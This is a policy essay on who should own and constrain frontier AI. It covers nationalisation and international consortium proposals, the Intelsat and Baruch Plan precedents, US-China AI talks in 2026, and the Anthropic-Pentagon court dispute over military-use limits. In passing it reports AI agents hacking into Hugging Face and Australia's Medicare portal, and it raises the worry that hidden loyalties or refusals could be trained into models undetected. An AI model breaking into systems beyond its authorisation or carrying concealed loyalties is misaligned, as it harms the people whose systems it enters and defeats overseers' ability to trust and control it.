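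Others want nationalisation because they distrust the companies' motives. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the models to serve democratic values instead of profit. Their proposal applies if the markets reject the companies. Anthropic has not met that condition, since it completed a record share sale in November. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold it.

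Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if one project replaced several. It concludes that the answer to its title question is very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that centralising would be harmful because it concentrates power.

A single project would, first, have no Western competitor to race against, though its own teams might compete. Forethought adds that regulation could restrain several competing companies, and that competition encourages them to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Later events have weakened both points. The White House's review of new models in June 2026 was voluntary, and no rival developer discovered the attack on Hugging Face because none could examine an unreleased prototype.

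The effect of pooling computing power on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and gains another six by pooling. It could then spend up to 18 months on safety before China caught up. If China responded by pooling its own resources and also gained six months, the lead would return to 12. Forethought also warns that a project whose purpose is to beat China would be politically harder to stop. The history of the first atomic bomb supports this. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the Allied programme. By late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany had no serious programme, but their own work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason.

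A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 49%, but it would also be a more valuable target. Despite extreme secrecy at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Forethought reasonably concludes that centralising would protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China.

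The analysis is strongest on power. A project without competitors has less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else falls further behind. Fewer outsiders have the expertise to detect that a model secretly serves one person. The project also becomes closer to the government, partly because a president can give one project much more attention than each of five. Its founders could promise to license its models widely and accept outside checks, but the people in charge could later abandon those promises, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling to survive.

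Several private projects may be less independent than this assumes. The government placed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them only after negotiations. Even so, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and went to court, which the head of a state laboratory could hardly have done.

Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer a single project, provided it would move more slowly. Forethought also assumes that the US government could regulate several companies well. That now looks optimistic, but Forethought points out that a good single project would need a competent government too.

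Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, fears the state more than the companies. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), he warns that a central government AI could rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This is a serious objection to a single state project with the only capable models. It is a much weaker objection to a golden share that lets the state stop a release but not change what a model tells its users.

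Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that he hopes the government will not take stakes in AI companies. According to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, he does not want the government involved in running such large companies, but he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. He would rely on voluntary pauses and existing law, including the rules the Federal Trade Commission enforces. But consumer protection law was a poor fit for the break-in at Hugging Face.

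Forethought suggests two arrangements between these positions. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with many companies that adapt and sell them. Or companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before building a significantly more capable one. That body would be easier to keep within its limits because it would not have the best model itself.

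## Choosing an owner: several states or investors worldwide

A government that owns or regulates its own developers has no authority over developers in other countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States and China each run a project with an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If an American institution cuts the American risk to 1%, the combined risk falls only to about 11%, because the Chinese risk is still 10%. The more careful country may also lose its lead, and officials who fear that have a reason to shorten testing.

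Lesser harms already cross borders. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, Australians had no vote over the company or over the American officials who might have supervised it. Shared ownership could give people in other countries such a vote, either through governments that jointly own a project or through investors who buy shares in companies.

### Intelsat and Comsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a communications satellite network alone. It led in the technology, and the telephone company AT&T was already planning a system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the government wanted partners anyway because it hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. It also needed other countries to build ground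 stations or let Americans build them.

In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a public task. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. Each group had six of the 15 board seats, and the president appointed the other three directors. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat, an international consortium that would own the satellites. Comsat managed the system and bought the technology from other companies.

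Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, however many countries joined.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional votes required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could then pass a proposal with the United States even if all of Europe opposed it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

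Comsat's position was awkward because it both managed Intelsat and cast the American votes on the committee that supervised its management. New agreements that took effect in 1973 moved management to Intelsat by 1979 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate in return for control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink.

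Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. It then faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rule against price discrimination forced it to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to seek goodwill in poor countries. Rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

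Comsat had been private from the start. In 2000, a US law removed the limits on who could own it, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin finished taking it over the same year. The law also pushed Intelsat towards privatisation by threatening its access to the American market.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share votes over a valuable technology if it keeps control at the beginning. But the bargain depended on a lead that everyone expected to fade. The first country to build superintelligence might see its lead grow, and a promise to renegotiate in ten years would then be worth very little to its partners. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to share votes in that case. A rival AI project could also cause a catastrophe, whereas the Soviet Union's rival network, set up in 1971, stayed small and endangered nobody.

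### Nine founders and a 52% vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's design to AI. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the advanced chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would give it a monopoly on the largest training runs. The project could then pause for a few months at a dangerous point without a competitor overtaking it.

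The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would get none. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the models, limiting the values it may give them, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

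At first, these rules would constrain the United States less than they seem to. If only the founders had votes, the American share would be 52 out of 67, or 78%, which is more than two-thirds. The only check would be that five of the other eight founders must agree. If every share eventually carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough, and the United States would need support from other shareholders if even one average-sized founder refused.

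The list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run, though the policy that ties the project's safeguards to its models' capabilities would need a two-thirds vote. Somebody designing for existential risk should add training runs to the list, since a model can do damage before anyone deploys it, as one did at Hugging Face.

The founders would also have some physical protection against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would then have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

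Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. They would also have to accept oversight to ensure the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as training methods improved.

Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. They would receive part of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

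Forethought says its support for this plan is tentative. It worries about bureaucracy and about power concentrating in one project, and the same worries led it to lean against centralising in its earlier paper on a single Western project. A permanent treaty would have to replace the interim one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and by then the country with 52% of the votes might not need its partners.

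### What foreign shareholders would control

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI development in companies, selling their shares around the world and making it difficult for any government to seize the companies. The plan could involve one company or several. Governments would still regulate them, and the plan relies mostly on that regulation to protect against dangerous models.

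In his example, investors from rival countries could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company could have three classes of share, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could hold the other two classes. The company could allocate the 1,000-vote shares to its founders or other important parties.

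Suppose the company has 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, all earning the same dividend. The votes are 900 + 900 + 10,000, or 11,800. Foreigners could then hold very different amounts of power for almost the same financial stake:

| Foreign holding | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 Class A, 40 Class B | 64.0% | 8.5% |
| 600 Class A, 40 Class B, 4 Class C | 64.4% | 42.4% |
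| 600 Class A, 40 Class B, 6 Class C | 64.6% | 59.3% |

A country that reached the 20% limit with Class A shares alone would have 1.7% of the votes. Control depends almost entirely on who gets the ten Class C shares. Anthropic's share classes similarly separate profits from votes.

With 59.3% of the votes, foreign owners could elect the board, which would choose what to develop and sell. But the US government could still ban a release, halt development until the company met safety standards, vet the staff or restrict exports. It could also tax the profits before foreign owners received any dividends.

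Bostrom wants the government to give up some other powers, such as nationalising the company, taxing it punitively or forcing foreigners to sell their shares. Because a later president could break such a pledge, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres abroad and keys that let a group of countries jointly shut down the American data centres. He also expects rich and powerful investors, including Americans, to defend a company they own shares in.

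Those investors would have the same reason to oppose a safety measure that cost them money. Treaty protection could make this worse. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned power company, took Germany to international arbitration after Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall about €1.4 billion to settle their disputes. A treaty protecting foreign shareholders in an AI company should therefore specify that a halt on safety grounds is not expropriation and does not entitle them to compensation.

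Bostrom also defends the plan as fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He calculates about 0.96 for a project that Americans own equally and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who calls nationalisation inclusive, but both figures are close to complete inequality, and the second measures wealth in shares, not votes over a training run.

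### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a sequence of stages that begins with national regulation and ends with shared ownership. In the first stage, each country would require its developers to report large training runs in advance. Regulators would later require a risk assessment before each run, and might eventually require developers to get approval for both training and release.

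An International AI Agency would then monitor whether countries were enforcing compatible rules. It is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield wants the AI agency to spread the benefits of AI and police its safeguards. Congress took a similar combination of duties away from the US Atomic Energy Commission, but the case for combining them is stronger internationally, because countries can refuse to join and may want something in return for admitting inspectors.

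A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries another reason to cooperate, because they could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly ties nuclear trade to inspection. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers.

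The last institution is a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot project and expand if that worked. It would get the newest chips first, which would let it absorb private projects without a formal ban on training elsewhere. Belfield compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access. He expects the United States to make the decisions and the allies to be content with consultation and the right to leave, because he thinks formal votes would risk deadlock.

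Belfield compares the allied partnership with private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. In his judgement, the partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The plan's first stage included a requirement that American developers report their largest training runs, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it. The argument from cost has also become weaker. Belfield thought training might become too expensive for private companies, but Anthropic's record share sale suggests that investors will still pay for it.

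### Military use, secrecy and speed

Intelsat mostly avoided arguments about military use because armed forces built their own satellite systems. Separate military projects would defeat the purpose of an AI monopoly, since they could be as dangerous as commercial ones.

Belfield's partnership would give the US government first access and the largest defence benefit. This makes American participation more likely, but an ally could pay for a weapon whose use it opposed. Forethought counts deployment as a major decision, so the other founders could presumably stop the Pentagon from using a model. The draft treaty doesn't specify which armed forces may use the models, and a president at war would probably not wait for five allies to agree. Under Bostrom's plan, foreign shareholders would have almost no say. The American government could use the Defense Production Act and its power as a large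 customer to put its own orders first. A Chinese fund might then own part of a company that was arming the United States, which both governments would dislike.

Sharing a project also gives more people a chance to steal from it. Bostrom doubts that an international body with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its models secret. But he and Forethought want data centres in several countries as protection against seizure, and every extra site needs guarding. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies, though he admits that the necessary vetting, travel restrictions and windowless rooms would make it harder to recruit researchers. He adds that secrecy can lead countries to overestimate their rivals. His example is the "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead that encouraged the United States to build more weapons. Requiring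 a project to tell its partners about each training run makes that kind of mistake less likely.

Bostrom's plan could start soonest, because the companies, stock markets and property laws already exist. Forethought can point to Intelsat, which went from an act of Congress to a signed agreement in two years. But the United States had much more bargaining power then, and allies that control essential chip machinery might hold out for better terms. Belfield expects his full sequence to take years or decades.

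### China outside the agreement

Forethought would invite China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, including its allocation as a country in good standing, and it would need more than a third to block a major decision. China would therefore have to stop its largest independent training runs and trust a project led by its main rival. If China stayed out, it would be excluded from AI trade with the members. That would hurt, but Chinese leaders might consider it safer than dependence.

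Belfield would exclude adversaries from his partnership because of the risk of espionage. He thinks a state that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalation, perhaps with cyberattacks or a blockade. Including allies might reassure such a state somewhat, because several governments would find it harder than one to plan a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also share some evidence of what it was training.

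China could invest under Bostrom's plan but would probably continue its own AI projects. He claims only that owning shares might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of those projects. This modest claim seems right, since dividends do not protect a country from a rival's weapons. Shareholding might matter more if both governments believed that the race was likely to kill everyone.

### The Baruch Plan

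In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the US government, presented the offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and inspect the remaining activities. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it.

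The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its veto over punishment while the United States still had the bomb. Five days after the Americans presented their plan, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls separately. The Americans would then have given up their advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

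Neither side compromised enough to reach an agreement. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviets would have vetoed any such plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The case shows how much the leading state wanted before it would give up its lead. It does not prove that a leading state never will, because the offer may have been sincere and Stalin, who had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, might have rejected any version of it. Intelsat succeeded on terms that let the United States keep its majority for years, and Forethought's 52% follows the same logic. Such terms make American consent more plausible but Chinese consent less so.

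Britain's experience is also a warning to allies. It sent scientists and research to the wartime bomb project, but a US law enacted in August 1946 cut it off from most American atomic information, and it went on to build its own bomb. A partner in Belfield's project, with a right to be consulted but no vote, could lose its access in the same way. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan are meant to prevent this, but the United States would have to agree to them before it has the lead it wants.

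The parties to an AI agreement could avoid some of the Baruch Plan's difficulty by making smaller concessions at the same time. Each might first report a few training runs, then admit inspectors to one data centre, without surrendering its whole project.

### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

The United States and China had not got that far by late November. In September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China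 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this and also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi speaking more generally of keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

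But on the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Trump conceded a weakness in using chips as leverage, since China also makes them and would make more if the United States stopped selling. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

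The incident channel is the most concrete result so far and could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack by the other. But governments can share only what they know, so each country would also need a compulsory reporting rule like the one Australia is considering.

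## Setting the terms of military use

A developer that sells a model to a military gives up most of its control over how the model is used, so the two need to agree beforehand on who decides which uses are acceptable. The developer can write limits into the contract. Otherwise the decision falls to the commander, to the legislature that writes the laws of war and surveillance, or to a court after something has gone wrong. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that the United States had settled little of this.

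### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and let it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding that it should.

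In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on military use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers, and a model could combine those with other records to track millions of people at once.

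Both uses matter to existential risk because they would let plotters stage a coup with fewer soldiers and informants. Anthropic's limits did much less to prevent loss of control. The terms allowed offensive hacking, which OpenAI's agents were practising when they broke into Hugging Face.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the new clause. That month American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as Maduro's capture. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials had begun to doubt that they could depend on Claude.

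On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

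Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* notes that OpenAI claimed to have the same safeguards the Pentagon had just rejected. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

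### Two laws, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one of them go directly to an appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
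| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin had blocked the first designation and the two public orders in March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its legal authority. She reasoned that an adversary who subverts a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with the company. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose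 another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also let the Pentagon break with Anthropic entirely instead of examining each system that used Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

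Her warning is plausible. As National Law Review points out, a software company that can cut off non-paying customers could also "deny" the government a service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company would be a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The majority accepted that a law about adversaries requires hostile intent and that Anthropic had none. But it found no causal connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and the ban, while Lin found that the advocacy was a main reason for it. The majority could point to years in which Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety and kept its government work. Lin's finding is supported by the Pentagon memo justifying the ban, in which Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly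 hostile manner through the press". She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. On this evidence, the refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

Michael had also warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. The government later dropped that claim, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a copy the Pentagon is running, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's description of the government's fallback argument that the company might train hidden limits into a future model and the tests might miss them.

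This fear is worth taking seriously, because if the Pentagon cannot find a refusal that a developer has hidden in a model, it probably cannot find a hidden loyalty to the developer's chief executive either. But any developer could hide such things, and excluding Anthropic does not make OpenAI's models safer.

Foretek (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court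 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic had standing to sue because it lost business. A person whom the military watched or targeted with Claude would have had to find out before they could sue. Judges are also reluctant to intervene in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It reasoned that a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk). It issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic sued.

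### Elected commanders and unelected vendors

A company that both writes and interprets limits on military operations has power over those operations without answering to the public. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, but they do not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan reliably if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer with ten minutes to respond to a missile attack cannot wait for a vendor's lawyers. A company that is allowed to refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally its owner dislikes.

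The argument is good, but it depends on somebody holding the military to account. Open Forum finds the Pentagon's position defensible for today's technology where civilian democratic oversight exists, but doubts it will stay defensible as AI spreads through security and civil life. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. When Hegseth made his demand, no American statute banned autonomous weapons. The main rule, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, was a directive that the Pentagon itself can rewrite.

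Anthropic's supporters worry about what other developers will learn from its treatment. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to MeriTalk, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

Anthropic's military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which a large developer could afford to lose for a principle. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It was rich enough to fight, and its record share sale in November suggests that investors were not deterred. A smaller developer might have dropped its limits on military use before anyone outside the company heard of them.

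These two arguments are more compatible than the quarrel suggests. An elected government should be free to reject a product whose limits it dislikes, and a company should be free to refuse a sale. The government is wrong to penalize the company beyond the lost contract. A law forbidding such penalties would protect a developer's freedom to set limits, but the Pentagon could still avoid those limits by buying from whichever competitor had the fewest. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

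### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, unlike Anthropic, could enforce its terms during an operation. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to switch it on there. He refused, and the drones lost their connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected himself because it had never been on.

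Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and he feared a nuclear response. That fear was not foolish, and anyone concerned about existential risk should hesitate to condemn someone for trying to avoid nuclear war. But Musk decided without an intelligence service to brief him or a legislature to question him, and the Ukrainians, who bore the consequences, could not appeal his decision. He later said that he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it.

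Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink cut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Outsiders could not easily check who was right, which is a problem in itself when a private company controls an army's communications.

In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink services in Ukraine. A government has more influence over a service it pays for under contract than over one that is donated, but the Pentagon would not publish the details. By contrast, the United States owns and runs GPS, so no private owner can withdraw it from an army.

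The Pentagon originally feared that Anthropic would be another Starlink, a vendor that could cut off a service the military relied on. That fear is reasonable when the vendor runs the model on its own computers, because it could block an account at any moment. It is much less reasonable when a copy runs inside a classified network. A military contract should therefore specify where the model runs and who can switch it off. If the vendor can, the contract should also name a public official who must consent first.

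### What secrecy does to oversight

The arrangement that stopped Anthropic from interfering with Claude also stopped the company from checking how the military used the model. Anthropic's limits on that use existed only in its contract. A monitor in Claude Gov, the military version, gives each request a risk score, but it cannot block requests and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak or from someone who volunteered the information.

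Michael's memo cites the executive's question about the operation as evidence against Anthropic, although nobody at the company had tried to stop anything. Staff at other vendors will probably conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

Secrecy also weakens the legislators who are supposed to replace the vendor's judgement with the public's. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing about a programme that monitored Americans' communications without warrants. He could not consult his staff or an outside expert, and he told the vice-president in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate the programme. The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

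Senator Ron Wyden had a different problem in 2013. He knew from secret briefings that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, but he could not lawfully say so. In an open hearing that March, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency did this, and Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. The public learned the truth three months later from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

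AI will make it harder for senators to use briefings that their staff cannot attend. Senators can understand a wiretap without technical help, but to judge whether a model chooses targets reliably, they need test results and a staff member who can interpret them.

The European Union has dealt with military AI mostly by excluding it from its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The exemption exists because EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for lethal force, but governments have discussed a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade without agreeing on one.

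The word "exclusively" limits the EU AI Act's military exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army has to comply, and the Act also applies if a police force uses a military system for ordinary investigations. The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general models when they put them on the European market, so a military model may share weights that somebody has assessed. But the Act does not require anyone to assess what happens when an army retrains those weights for its own use. This is a serious gap for existential risk, because the retraining may remove the safeguards that the assessment relied on.

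### Limits that do not depend on the vendor

Congress could write the limits into law. They would then bind every supplier, so none would lose a contract by insisting on them, and "all lawful uses" would exclude whatever Congress had banned. Congress has made a small start with the defence act for 2025, which says it is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy carries no penalty.

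A stricter law could fail because of how government lawyers interpret it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 American forces were still bombing Libya past that limit, and President Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the campaign did not amount to hostilities. A ban on killing without human judgement would be open to similar interpretation. If an officer spent an hour approving 300 targets selected by a model, an average of 12 seconds each, a government lawyer could call that human judgement. Congress would do better to specify what an officer must see and do before approving an attack, even though it would have to revise the details as weapons change.

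Inspectors with security clearance could check the records that vendors and most legislators cannot see. They would need access to the model's logs and test results, and the right to question the people who used it. The Pentagon already has an inspector general with wide access, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who then held the post, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. An inspector whom the president can remove so easily will hesitate to report on something the president wants. A second team of inspectors that answered to Congress would be harder to silence, provided that the Pentagon could not decide which of its members received clearance.

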